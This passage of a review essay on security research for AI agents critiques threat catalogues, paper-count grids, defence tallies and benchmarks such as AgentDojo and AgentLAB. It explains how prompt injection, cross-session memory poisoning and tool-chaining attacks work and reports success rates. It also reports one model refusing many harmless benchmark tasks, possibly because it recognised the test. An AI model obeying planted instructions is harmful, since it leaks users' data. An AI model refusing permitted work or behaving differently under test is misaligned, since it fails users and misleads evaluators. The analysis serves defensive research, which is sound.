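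The abstract also states that no framework covers a majority of the threats in any category. That cannot be true if "coverage" has the same meaning as in the 65.3% figure. The overall share of threats covered is a weighted average of the shares in the nine categories, so if OWASP's work covered 65.3% of all the threats, it must have covered at least that share in at least one category.

The two statements must therefore use different measures. Scores may run from 1 to 3, which fits the published means, and 65.3% may be OWASP's average score divided by the maximum. The average would then be about 1.96, just under the expected minimum. On this scale, a framework that addressed no threats would still get 33%, and OWASP's work would be only about 48% of the way from the lowest possible score to the highest. This formula is a guess, but it would make the 65.3% much more consistent with the statement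 about categories.

If the scale does run from 1 to 3, the category means are easier to interpret than the percentage. Each score above the minimum adds at least one point, so a mean of 1.231 implies that at most 23% of the scores for non-determinism were above the minimum. The frameworks do seem to offer little on that category. But OWASP's 65.3% does not measure the share of a security team's problems that its guidance would solve.

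The threat list needs as much scrutiny as the scores, because a generative AI model produced the candidates. Nguyen and colleagues assembled an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems, then prompted the model to look for threats in each component and explain how each threat differed from the known risks of single AI systems. The model produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI did the initial review, checking whether the threats were technically sound, specific to multi-agent systems and distinct from older risks. Threats that failed were revised or removed.

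The abstract says "domain experts" validated the threats, but the method section describes only one reviewer for this first round. The next phase still had about 1,700 threats, so the review probably removed few. The literature survey meant to examine each threat individually was unfinished when the paper was published.

Asking a model to explain why a threat is specific to multi-agent systems is also a weak filter, because a model can nearly always produce an explanation. The catalogue behind the 193 items shows some signs of this weakness. One entry covers interfaces that hide which tools they run, including tools that run when a user accepts an inline suggestion, and a later entry covers inline suggestions again. Self-replicating instructions in a shared conversation history appear twice, once in general form and once for AutoGen, a framework for building agents.

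Other entries are extremely specific. One concerns records of where data came from, which can be lost when a company switches brands of vector database (a store that retrieves text by similarity of meaning). NIST's framework is a general guide to managing risk, and it isn't obvious that it should mention this. Some of the low scores therefore reflect a difference in level of detail, which favours documents written specifically about agents. The ranking is still some help to a team choosing which framework to read first, but it contains no evidence that teams following the top framework suffer fewer attacks.

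### 116 papers on a grid

Chu counted research papers instead, using the grid of seven layers and four classes of delay from the previous section. T1 and T2 are the fast classes, where the delay falls within one session, and T3 and T4 are the slow ones. Some papers fall in more than one cell, so the 116 papers produce 144 assignments.

| Layer | All classes | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | Slow (T3 + T4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
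| L1 Foundation | 32 | 13 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| L2 Cognitive | 22 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| L3 Memory | 25 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| L4 Tool execution | 27 | 13 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| L5 Coordination | 15 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| L6 Ecosystem | 12 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| L7 Governance | 11 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| All layers | 144 | 63 | 42 | 21 | 18 | 39 |

Chu's main finding is that the six cells where the top three layers meet the two slow classes hold 9 assignments, or 6.3% of the total. Chu calls these cells the under-studied zone.

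Whether 9 is surprisingly low depends on the comparison. If research were spread evenly over the 28 cells, these six would hold about 31 assignments, so 9 looks like severe neglect. But research isn't spread evenly in either direction. The top three layers have only 38 assignments at any speed, and slow attacks have only 39 at any layer. If layer and delay had nothing to do with each other, those two totals alone would predict

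$$\frac{38 \times 39}{144} \approx 10.3$$

assignments in the zone. The actual number is 9, a difference of little more than one.

Slow attacks account for 24% of the assignments in the top three layers (9 of 38) and 28% in the lower four (30 of 106). Reclassifying two fast top-layer assignments as slow would make the share slightly higher in the top layers than in the lower four.

The table therefore shows two separate shortages. Researchers have written less about coordination, ecosystems and governance than about single agents, and less about slow attacks than about fast ones. Nine is a small count for the combination, but the table gives hardly any evidence that researchers have neglected it beyond these two shortages. This matters for funding decisions because slow attacks on the lower layers are nearly as scarce, relative to fast ones, as slow attacks on the upper layers.

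Chu notes that two of the three papers in the slow governance cell are really about the model's weights and also appear in the cognitive row. Removing these two entries makes the combination look slightly worse, with 7 assignments in the zone against a predicted 9.4, but the difference is still only two or three assignments.

### Is the neglected research about the worst threats?

Chu also asserts that attacks in the zone have the highest real-world severity, so that research effort and severity are inversely correlated. This would be the review's most important result if true, but Chu assigns no severity scores to attacks or cells and calculates no correlation.

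The examples don't support it well either. Chu names covert collusion between agents, corruption of long-term memory, and misaligned agents. But elsewhere Chu places memory corruption at L3 and covert collusion at T1 to T2, both outside the zone, so only misalignment belongs there. Chu also writes that the tool layer has the largest body of documented real-world attacks, and that layer is one of the best studied.

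Slow attacks on shared infrastructure could still be the most damaging. An attack that nobody notices for months has more time to do harm, and one poisoned component can reach many users. To test this, people who don't know how many papers cover each cell would need to estimate the harm for each one, such as money lost, records exposed or systems affected.

### How the coding rules affect the grid

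Chu's rule assigns ambiguous papers to the lower layer and the faster class. The zone consists of high layers and slow classes, so the rule can only move papers out of it. Chu calls the rule conservative, but a rule that was conservative about the main finding would move ambiguous papers into the zone.

The ecosystem row shows the effect of the definitions most clearly. T3 requires a write to the agent's memory, and a hidden payload counts as T4 only if it is in a model's weights or training data, which normally puts the paper in the foundation layer. Few ecosystem attacks can therefore qualify as slow, and the row's two slow cells contain one assignment in total. The Postmark server leaked emails over an extended period, which most people would call slow, but Chu classes attacks of this kind as T2.

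Chu tested how stable the 6.3% is by dropping a random tenth of the papers thousands of times and, separately, by moving assignments between cells at random. These tests gave shares between 4.8% and 8.3%. Chu also recoded the eight most doubtful papers in the alternative way, which changed the zone's count by two at most. The zone is therefore sparse under a range of random errors, but Chu acknowledges that these tests can't detect a consistent bias in one direction. Two more assignments would also be enough to bring the zone up to roughly what the row and column totals predict.

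The published details also contain some slips. Chu reports that 26 papers were assigned to two cells each and two papers to three, which would give 146 assignments instead of 144. The discrepancy hardly affects the percentages, but it is a reason not to base an argument on a single cell containing one paper.

### Twelve defences and ten properties

Chen and colleagues took twelve defence systems and checked each one against ten properties that they think a production agent platform should have.

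| Property | Systems that address it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Tool-use mediation (checking actions before they run) | 11 |
| Input isolation (keeping untrusted content apart from instructions) | 6 |
| Policy expressiveness | 6 |
| Auditability | 4 |
| Backward compatibility | 4 |
| Runtime containment | 2 |
| Deployability | 2 |
| Operational recovery | 2 |
| Supply-chain provenance | 1 |
| Memory integrity | 0 |

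These totals include partial coverage. Of the eleven systems counted as mediating tool use, for example, eight address it explicitly and three only partly or implicitly. The twelve systems together receive 38 of 120 possible marks, 11 of them for tool use.

The concentration on tool use makes sense because a tool call is the point at which a model's text turns into an action, and ordinary software can inspect the call's name and arguments. Memory entries and third-party packages are harder to check because people may not know what a harmful one looks like until much later.

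The low totals need careful reading because most research papers propose one mechanism, so a system that does one job well will earn few marks. Together, the twelve systems address nine of the ten properties, but that doesn't mean a company could simply install them all, since Chen and colleagues found that no two share a policy language.

Containment and provenance also look scarcer in this table than they are in practice. The 50 papers in the review include five pieces of older engineering work, such as one on how the Chrome browser isolates websites from each other and others on tools for signing software and recording how it was built, but none of these is among the twelve systems. Commercial agents also have containment, such as the Codex sandbox. The counts of 2 and 1 are better evidence that research on agent defences rarely deals with these older techniques than that developers have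 nothing to use.

The zero for memory integrity applies only to the twelve systems in the sample, and memory defences exist outside it. Chen and colleagues cite one that authenticates what an agent writes to memory and checks where entries came from. Chu, whose search ended a month later, lists three classes of memory defence: access control, agreement between several sources before an entry is stored, and rules that limit how memory may change. The count doesn't measure how well these defences work.

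Chu also plotted 15 classes of defence on the same grid of layers and delays. Seven of the 28 cells have no defence, and Chu reports documented attacks in three of those seven. In the paper grid above, however, six of the seven contain papers. One of these, the cell for dormant attacks on the foundation model, has six assignments, including a published attack on the neurons responsible for a model's safe behaviour. The mismatch between attacks and defences therefore seems wider than Chu's summary suggests.

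For that cell, though, Chu elsewhere recommends auditing models for backdoors and inspecting their internal workings, so whether it is empty depends on whether those recommendations count as defences. Chu also warns that the map shows what defences claim to cover, without evidence that they succeed, so a filled cell may contain only a defence that has never been tested against the attack. An empty cell could mean that no defence exists.

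### Comparing the three reviews

Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies, then looked more closely at the 22 that had carried out at least one attack on an agent and published some of their materials, such as code or test data. This makes it possible to compare three reviews that sampled roughly the same field in different ways.

| | Chen and colleagues | Baek and colleagues | Chu |
|---|---|---|---|
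| Papers | 50 | 66, of which 22 in detail | 116 |
| Period | January 2023 to March 2026, plus older engineering work | 2022 to 2026 | January 2021 to April 2026 |
| Attacks on models alone | Excluded | Excluded unless they involve an agent's own capabilities | Some included |
| Memory | 3 papers assigned to the memory phase; 0 of 12 defences | Among the best-covered threats | 25 of 144 assignments; 3 of 15 defence classes |
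| Thin areas | Supply chain, deployment, governance by organisations | Human oversight, governance, attacks across sessions | Coordination, ecosystem, governance, slow attacks |

The reviews agree most clearly that governance gets little coverage. In Chen and colleagues' sample, 3 of 50 papers concern the boundary between an organisation and the people operating its agents. Governance is the smallest row in Chu's grid, and Baek and colleagues also find little on governance or human oversight.

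They also broadly agree that the supply chain gets little coverage. Only 2 of Chen and colleagues' 50 papers deal with the boundary around registries, and both come from the older engineering work. Chu's ecosystem layer has 12 of 144 assignments. Baek and colleagues report thin coverage of systemic threats, which include compromised dependencies and updates.

The evidence on multi-agent systems supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Of Baek and colleagues' 22 studies, 16 tested a single agent and six tested several. In Chu's paper, coordination between agents accounts for about a tenth of the assignments.

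This agreement is some evidence, but weaker than three independent results would be. The same well-known tests of agent security, including AgentDojo and InjecAgent, appear in all three reviews, and two of the reviews have authors at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. If the search tools that all three teams used tend to miss a certain kind of work, all three reviews will report the same gap.

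Supply-chain research is probably an example of this. The academic literature on supply chains is thin, but defenders may know more about these attacks than the paper counts suggest. Security companies often report malicious tool servers and packages in blog posts and advisories, as Snyk did with the Postmark server. Chu says the search systematically excluded vendor advisories, red-team reports and talks at hacker conferences, except for a few found through citations. Chu also required at least 20 citations for most preprints from before 2025. Baek and colleagues' requirement for public materials may have a similar effect, because a test set is easier to publish than a study of a live registry or of one company's approval process.

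### Why the reviews disagree about memory

Memory is badly neglected according to some reviews and one of the best-studied topics according to others, mostly because the reviews count different things.

Chu's memory layer includes attacks on the document collections that a model searches before answering, and many papers cover those attacks. Chen and colleagues use "memory" as one of several labels for the engineering phase a paper addresses, so a study that poisons an agent's memory to test it could fall under testing instead. Their zero is a count of defences, whereas Baek and colleagues looked at studies that carry out attacks.

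The reviews agree much more closely about attacks that cross from one session to another. Only 6 of Chu's 25 memory assignments are in T3, and 17 concern effects within a single session. Baek and colleagues find plenty of work on memory poisoning but much less on compromise across sessions. These findings suggest that researchers have repeatedly shown that an attacker can corrupt what an agent retrieves, but have less often followed the corrupted entry into later, unrelated work. They have also published fewer defences than attacks.

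Chu's largest row is the foundation layer, with 32 assignments. Some of its papers attack models without involving an agent, and the other two reviews would probably have left those papers out. Without that row, the under-studied zone's share rises from 6.3% to 8%. The gap remains, but the percentage depends partly on how much general language model research the total includes.

High counts can also mislead. In Chen and colleagues' tally of papers by engineering phase, operations has the highest total, with 20, ahead of testing with 19. But they consider operations under-studied, because most of the 20 mention it only in passing and just two papers have it as their main subject.

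### One coder and a fast-moving field

Chu's grid and Chen and colleagues' review each had a single coder, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have made the same choices. Chu doesn't claim that any cell is accurate to better than plus or minus one paper. An error of that size hardly matters for a cell with 13 papers, but a cell with one paper could really have none or two, so a topic that looks neglected may be untouched.

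Chen and colleagues suggest that future reviews should have a second person code a random fifth of the papers and report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

The correction matters for rare categories. If two coders each put 6% of papers in Chu's under-studied zone, they would agree on about 89% of all papers even if they picked their 6% at random, because nearly all papers fall outside the zone. If they actually agreed on about 90%, kappa would be only about 0.11, which means very little agreement on the category the argument depends on.

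The field also moves so quickly that a count accurate at its cut-off can be out of date within months. Of the 50 papers Chen and colleagues reviewed, 31 date from 2025, and 37 were still preprints at the time. Both searches ended in spring 2026.

Chu's own update gives the best view of how quickly gaps can close. After the search was extended to cover May 2025 to April 2026, three sparse cells filled up considerably:

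| Cell | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant attacks in the foundation model (L1, T4) | 2 | 6 |
| Memory attacks across sessions (L3, T3) | 3 | 6 |
| Immediate attacks through the ecosystem (L6, T1) | 4 | 8 |

The ecosystem cell grew through work on the Model Context Protocol, and Chu no longer considers the cell short of data. Articles that still describe attacks through tool servers as almost unstudied therefore rely on an old count.

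Part of the increase comes from the selection rules. For recent preprints, Chu dropped the citation requirement but accepted only those that contributed to a gap already identified. This rule admitted 26 of the 116 papers. It was sensible, since a new paper has had no time to collect citations, but it favours new papers in sparse cells, so the three increases probably overstate how far the field has shifted.

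Even with that help, the under-studied zone grew only from 8 to 9 assignments. Chu takes this as confirmation that the gap is structural. But the update added 22 papers. At Chu's average of 1.24 assignments per paper and the zone's usual 6% share, the zone would have gained about 1.7 assignments if researchers' interest in it had not changed. The actual gain of one is close to that.

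## What security benchmarks measure and what they leave out

A security benchmark for agents is a set of tasks, attacks and scoring rules that researchers use to test different agents and defences. When a study reports that an attack succeeded 30% of the time, what that figure means depends largely on the benchmark.

### How AgentDojo works

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built simulated environments for office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking. Each security test has four parts:

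1. The user gives the agent a legitimate task, such as summarising the day's appointments.
2. The attacker has a goal, such as obtaining a security code, and plants text where the agent will read it, for example in an email.
3. One check determines whether the attacker reached the goal.
4. Another check determines whether the agent completed the user's task.

Both checks are ordinary code that inspects the environment after the run, for instance to see whether the agent sent an email. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because planted text that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

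The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment. Banking has 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals, which makes 144 cases, and the four environments together have 629. These cases reuse 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, so they amount to far fewer than 629 independent tests. Each attacker goal in the office environment appears in 40 cases, so a model that learns to refuse one goal improves on all 40. The benchmark has since grown to over 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

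AgentDojo reports three numbers:

- **Benign utility:** the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks.
- **Utility under attack:** the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- **Targeted attack success rate:** the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

The last two don't have to add up to 100%, because an agent can fail the user without helping the attacker. One defence in the 2024 tests stopped the agent whenever a detector flagged a tool's output. It blocked many attacks, but its false alarms stopped a lot of legitimate work.

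The 2024 models solved less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Under the strongest version of the main attack, GPT-4o, one of the most capable models at the time, carried out the attacker's goal in 47.7% of cases. When it had to choose its tools before reading any untrusted data, the rate fell to 7.5%. Filtering tools this way can't help when the user's task and the attack need the same tools, as they did in 17% of cases.

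### Three meanings of "attack success"

Baek and colleagues distinguish three levels of attack success. In model compromise, hostile content changes the model's response. In agent compromise, it changes the agent's goal, stored state, plan or chosen action. System impact requires a verifiable effect, such as an unauthorised or harmful change to a file or account.

In a hypothetical test, testers run the earlier documentation task 200 times with a GitHub issue that contains a request for the developer's cloud keys.

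| Level | What the testers count | Runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model compromise | The model's response accepts the planted request | 80 | 40% |
| Agent compromise | The agent issues a call to send the keys | 50 | 25% |
| System impact | The keys reach the attacker's server | 20 | 10% |

All three rates describe the same runs. In 30 runs the agent tried to send the keys but failed, perhaps because the host program refused the call or the agent got the address wrong.

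Whether a defence appears to work can also depend on which level a study measures. If the host program blocks requests to unfamiliar servers, the keys might get out in 2 runs instead of 20, while the other two counts stay at 80 and 50. A study of model compromise would find no effect, while a study of system impact would find 90% fewer thefts.

AgentDojo measures system impact, but in a simulation. InjecAgent, an older benchmark, gives the model a single hostile tool output and does not test how the model plans, so a successful attack is closer to agent compromise. Baek and colleagues give the example of an experiment with tampered messages between agents. An attack counted as successful if it changed the agents' answers to a multiple-choice test as the attacker wanted, even if the agents took no action outside the conversation.

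System impact is usually the most relevant level for a company deciding whether to deploy an agent, but a low attack success rate at this level doesn't always mean the agent resists attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often accepted the attacker's task but failed to complete it, a form of protection that disappears when the model improves.

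The success check can also hide partial damage. One attacker goal in the travel environment requires the agent to book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o never did both, so the success rate was 0%, but it often did one of them. An attack that leaked the user's data without booking the hotel would count as a failure.

### Scores of newer models

AgentDojo's original attack has become much less effective against some models. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on several models from 2025 and found success rates of 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2% for GPT-5.1 and 41% for Gemini 3 Flash. These results are good evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 resist one familiar attack, but weaker evidence that they would resist an attacker who can change the wording after each failure.

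The latest models can't be compared on a single benchmark because their developers don't all report the same one. In June 2026, VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents and found that Meta used AgentDojo, Anthropic used several other tests, OpenAI used an internal test of connectors to outside services, and Google published no prompt injection test.

The Anthropic results show how much a score depends on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attack attempts on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

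If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, 20 attempts would be enough to succeed about 98% of the time:

$$1-(1-0.178)^{20} \approx 0.98.$$

The much slower rise suggests that some scenarios are easy to attack and others very hard; about a fifth withstood all 200 attempts. An average over single attempts is therefore a poor estimate of how often an attacker who can keep trying will succeed. In the invented example, suppose the 200 runs consisted of four attempts at each of 50 scenarios, and the 20 thefts occurred in 15 of those scenarios. The success rate would be 10% per attempt but 30% per scenario.

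Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, did far better. The Decoder reported that no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. It also reported a 2.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. With no successes in $n$ independent tests, the true success rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, which is 2.3% for the browser scenarios. This bound applies to real attacks only if they resemble the tests.

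*ENT-IPI Bench*, a benchmark from August 2026, reported much worse results. Cohen and Segal (2026) ran eight leading models as enterprise agents in 147 adversarial scenarios from seven industries and reported that every model failed most of the scenarios. The benchmark comes from Alice, a vendor with a commercial interest in such findings. Both sets of results could still be right, because an agent can be safe in a browser test and unsafe in a company's internal workflow, and the two tests may count different outcomes as failures.

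*StepGuard* (2026) uses another recent benchmark, AgentDyn, to test a model that guards an agent. It describes AgentDyn as having longer tasks, requiring the agent to replan, and including helpful instructions from third parties. A defence could block many attacks by ignoring every instruction in a tool's output, but it would then also ignore a project's legitimate setup guide. A benchmark in which all third-party instructions are hostile would not reveal this problem.

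### Attacks that wait for a later session

Chen and colleagues write that no current benchmark tests persistence across sessions, supply-chain compromise or recovery from incidents. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged part of this gap in their benchmark, AgentDojo. It didn't cover a user who gives an agent several tasks without resetting its context, so it couldn't test attacks in which planted text stays in the context until a later task gives the agent the tools the attack needs.

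AgentLAB contradicts the claim about sessions. It has 644 test cases in 28 environments and five types of attack that unfold over many steps. Its memory poisoning attack has two phases:

1. The agent reads hostile content during ordinary work, and its memory system stores part of that content as a preference of the user.
2. In a later session, the agent receives a risky request that it would normally refuse. The memory system retrieves the planted preference, which makes the request seem acceptable.

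AgentLAB appeared in February 2026, within Chen and colleagues' search period, so the claim was already too strong when they made it. The part about supply chains also needs qualifying because MCPTox and MCP Security Bench test malicious tools, although that differs from testing how a registry admits or removes them.

The two phases matter because models and defences that handle other injections well can do badly against planted memories. This table compares memory poisoning with task injection, in which several pieces of planted text gradually lead the agent from the user's task to the attacker's. The detector is a small model that checks the data that tools return for malicious instructions.

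| Model | Task injection | With detector | Memory poisoning | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 38.8% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.5% | 2.8% | 51.3% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.1% | 13.8% | 67.3% | 55.1% |
| GPT-4o | 79.9% | 12.7% | 63.3% | 31.6% |
| Qwen-3 | 93.1% | 6.9% | 48.0% | 41.2% |
| Llama-3.1 | 86.8% | 35.4% | 34.6% | 30.9% |

The detector that Jiang and colleagues tested greatly reduced task injection on every model that was vulnerable to it, but did little against memory poisoning on most models, possibly because a planted preference doesn't look like an instruction. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that defences built for single injections don't reliably stop long attacks.

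The memory rates may overstate the effect of poisoning, because Jiang and colleagues chose harmful tasks that a GPT-5.1 monitor consistently refused, and another model might comply with some of them even with a clean memory. AgentLAB lets a language model judge success by comparing the agent's actions with a reference sequence, which carries some of the risk that AgentDojo's coded checks avoid.

AgentLAB's overall scores average five attack types, but the user is the attacker in two of them, so the scores mix misuse by users with attacks on users. The overall score for GPT-5.1 also appears to be a mistake. The paper gives 69.9%, but the five rates average 60.2%. The other models' averages are correct.

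AgentLAB covers attacks across sessions but doesn't fully measure persistence. Its main metrics are the success rate and the number of turns an attack needs. These don't measure how many unrelated sessions a planted entry survives, or whether an operator could find and delete it.

### Measuring the platform around the model

Chen and colleagues also checked ten benchmarks, including AgentDojo, against eight measures of the platform on which an agent runs.

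| Measure | What it would show | Benchmarks covering it, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability overreach | How often tool use exceeds declared permissions | 0 |
| Time to recovery | How quickly the system recovers from a compromise | 0 |
| Provenance completeness | Whether actions and memory entries have verifiable sources | 0 |
| Plan mutation coverage | Whether a changed plan requires new authorisation | 0 |
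| Memory persistence across sessions | Whether contamination lasts into later sessions | 1, partly |
| Audit breadth | Whether logs record everything they should | 0 |
| Revocation time | How quickly withdrawing a permission contains the damage | 0 |
| Efficiency under safeguards | How much useful work the agent does with defences on | 3, partly |

The ten benchmarks leave six of the eight measures uncovered. They can still be good tests of whether attacks work and whether agents remain useful, which is mostly what they are for. But a company can learn almost nothing from a good score about what will happen after an attack succeeds.

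Chen and colleagues judge the benchmarks slightly too harshly on efficiency when they say that none measures usefulness under stronger architectural controls, such as enforced permissions. AgentDojo's tool filter, which limits the agent to tools chosen in advance, is a simple version of such a control, and the 2024 tests measured its effect on ordinary tasks.

Benchmarks leave out some measures, such as capability overreach, because most agents lack the information needed to calculate them. Capability overreach is the share of tool calls that fall outside the agent's declared permissions, so a tester needs a permission manifest, a machine-readable list of what the agent or tool may do. In the documentation run, nearly everyone would agree that the agent shouldn't read cloud keys, but whether it may open a neighbouring project to copy the style of its documentation is less obvious. Without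 a manifest, two testers could watch the same run and report different rates.

Lotfi, Karim and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing Agentic AI* that most agent benchmarks come with no concrete policy. For each user task, AgentDojo includes a sequence of tool calls that solves it. Treating that sequence as the manifest would be too strict, because an agent may have a good reason to solve the task differently.

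Chen and colleagues argue that overreach can't be measured until permission manifests are standardised. That seems right for comparing commercial products, but benchmark designers could write manifests for their own simulated tasks now. Such a benchmark would measure how well an agent respects the permissions in its manifest, but not whether a real product declares sensible ones.

Manifests would also miss harm caused by a combination of permitted calls. In AgentLAB's tool chaining attack, a malicious user divides a harmful task into calls that each look harmless, and this worked between 73% and 96% of the time. If the manifest allowed every call, the overreach rate would be zero even when the attack succeeded. Lotfi and colleagues describe a similar problem without an attacker, in which a mobile network agent gradually takes capacity away from emergency services. Each change passes its own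 check, but together the changes violate a recovery time requirement.

Other measures need different features that benchmarks lack. A revocation test needs permissions that someone can withdraw during a run, and a recovery test needs a definition of "recovered" and a person or program to do the repair. Provenance should be easier to test, because the designers of a simulation know where they planted every hostile item and could check whether the agent's records trace an action back to the item that caused it.

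### Single agents and fixed attacks

Baek and colleagues examined 11 benchmarks and found that all except TAMAS test single agents. Only three of the 11, InjecAgent, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, are also in Chen and colleagues' sample. Together, the two reviews cover 18 benchmarks, and the zeros on the scorecard apply to only ten of them.

Of the 22 attack studies that Baek and colleagues read in detail, seven also tested a defence. They warn that this count doesn't show whether the defences worked or whether the attackers adapted to them. Adaptation matters because a defence can easily stop one particular attack. In AgentDojo, for example, repeating the user's request after each tool call was a reasonable defence against the standard attack, but Debenedetti and colleagues doubted that it would hold against an attacker who knew about it. They designed AgentDojo to let researchers add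 new attacks, so two papers reporting AgentDojo scores may have used attacks of very different strength.

A useful defence test would therefore specify what the attacker knows and how many attempts they get. It would also report the defence's overhead, such as extra model calls, delays and requests for human approval.

### Repeating a test

An agent test is harder to repeat than a test of a model's answer to one question, because the same model and prompt can lead to different actions if the agent's memory or a tool's response has changed. Baek and colleagues recommend recording the model's version and settings, the prompts, the tools' versions and permissions, the starting memory and environment, the arrangement of agents, and a full trace of each run. Published code alone doesn't include all of this, and it may rely on a commercial model or outside service that later changes.

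GPT-4o's AgentDojo scores are hard to compare across papers. In the original tests, the strongest version of the main attack succeeded 47.7% of the time, while Jiang and colleagues reported 62.5% for what they describe as the same attack. Their six published rates all correspond to whole numbers out of 144, so they probably ran 144 cases instead of the full 629. The model's version or settings may also have differed. A reader who compared the two rates directly could wrongly conclude that GPT-4o had become less secure.

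A test score can also depend on the product around the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that its prompt injection tests include the fallback used in its products, in which a classifier can block a request and send it to the older Opus 4.8. This is a sensible way to test what customers will use, but the score then reflects two models and a classifier, so someone who runs Fable 5.1 without the fallback may get a different result.

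## Whether the model can tell instructions from data

Most agents rely on the model to follow instructions only from its principals and to treat everything else it reads as information. In the documentation run, an agent that reads an issue asking for the developer's cloud keys should be able to mention the request in its summary without sending the keys. Anthropic and OpenAI both train their models to behave this way.

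The assumption is fragile because the model receives everything as one stream of text. As Costa, Köpf and colleagues explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), the host program stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or tool, and joins them into a single string before each query. The role markers are tokens in that string. Training teaches the model to give them weight, but nothing prevents a persuasive sentence in a tool's output from outweighing them.

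Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, compare this problem to one in the standard design of digital computers, which keeps programs and data in the same memory and so lets hostile data act as a program. Engineers responded with hardware that can mark a region of memory as writable or executable, but not both. A model's context has no equivalent protection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that attackers partly got around the hardware protection by reusing code that was already in memory.

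A perfect barrier between instructions and data would also block instructions that an agent should follow, such as those in the setup guide mentioned earlier, so someone or something must still decide which ones to accept. The barrier also wouldn't protect against false data. If an issue gives the wrong version number, the agent can put that error in the documentation even though the issue contains no instructions.

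### One cause for every tool attack?

Chu reports that every documented attack in the survey's tool layer, which has 27 paper assignments, occurs because the agent uses a tool's output in its planning without marking the output as untrusted. Lotfi and colleagues similarly trace prompt injection, poisoned memory and poisoned tool descriptions to the lack of a reliable separation between data and instructions.

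"Every" is too strong, and Chu writes "nearly all" when summarising the layer. The layer also includes studies in which researchers directed agents to exploit software vulnerabilities, where a trust label on tool outputs would have made no difference. In another class of attack, each tool call is authorised but the calls together give the agent too much access. The finding is sound for indirect prompt injection, but it is close to a definition, since the attack consists of an agent obeying text it should have distrusted.

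Chu concludes that a tool-layer defence without trust labels treats only symptoms. But a label has no effect unless the model acts on it or other software enforces it. If this is left to the model, the defence depends on how well the model resists planted instructions.

### How well models resist

The best-known evidence comes from a public contest in March and April 2025, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) by the testing company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. More than 62,000 of their about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

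Attacks through third-party data succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. A session could include several attempts, so these rates are higher than the success rate per attempt. The gap was wider when the attacker wanted a forbidden action (36.8% against 4.2%), so differences in attackers' goals don't fully explain it. However, some of the successful attacks might have alerted a real user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) points out that this test and similar ones didn't require attackers to conceal what they had done.

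The organisers then tried 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. Models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attempt per scenario, and in nearly 100% with ten attempts for most models. Because these attacks had already worked, the rates apply to an attacker with a good collection of attacks rather than a typical one.

Published defences have also done badly against attackers who adapt to them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Nasr and colleagues in which a combination of two training-based defences failed every time. Twelve other defences that depend on models or detectors failed about as easily.

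Newer models resist fixed attacks much better than older ones. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models with no added defence.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed, no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% |
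| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% |

GPT-5.5 had the most impressive result, because it resisted every attack and still completed most of its tasks. Flash Lite had a low attack success rate, but probably more because it is less capable than because it resists attacks, as with the weaker models in the original AgentDojo tests.

Fable 5's results are harder to interpret. Peters-Gill and colleagues say it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated AgentDojo's environment with attacks. Those can't all have been outright refusals in the runs above, because it completed 69.1% of the tasks there. But if a model does recognise a benchmark, its score may overstate its resistance in ordinary use.

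These results don't show that GPT-5.5 would withstand an attacker who keeps revising the text. Peters-Gill and colleagues themselves warn that large-scale adaptive testing has found successful attacks on every frontier model it covered. The developers' 2026 results, described in the previous section, also leave this uncertain.

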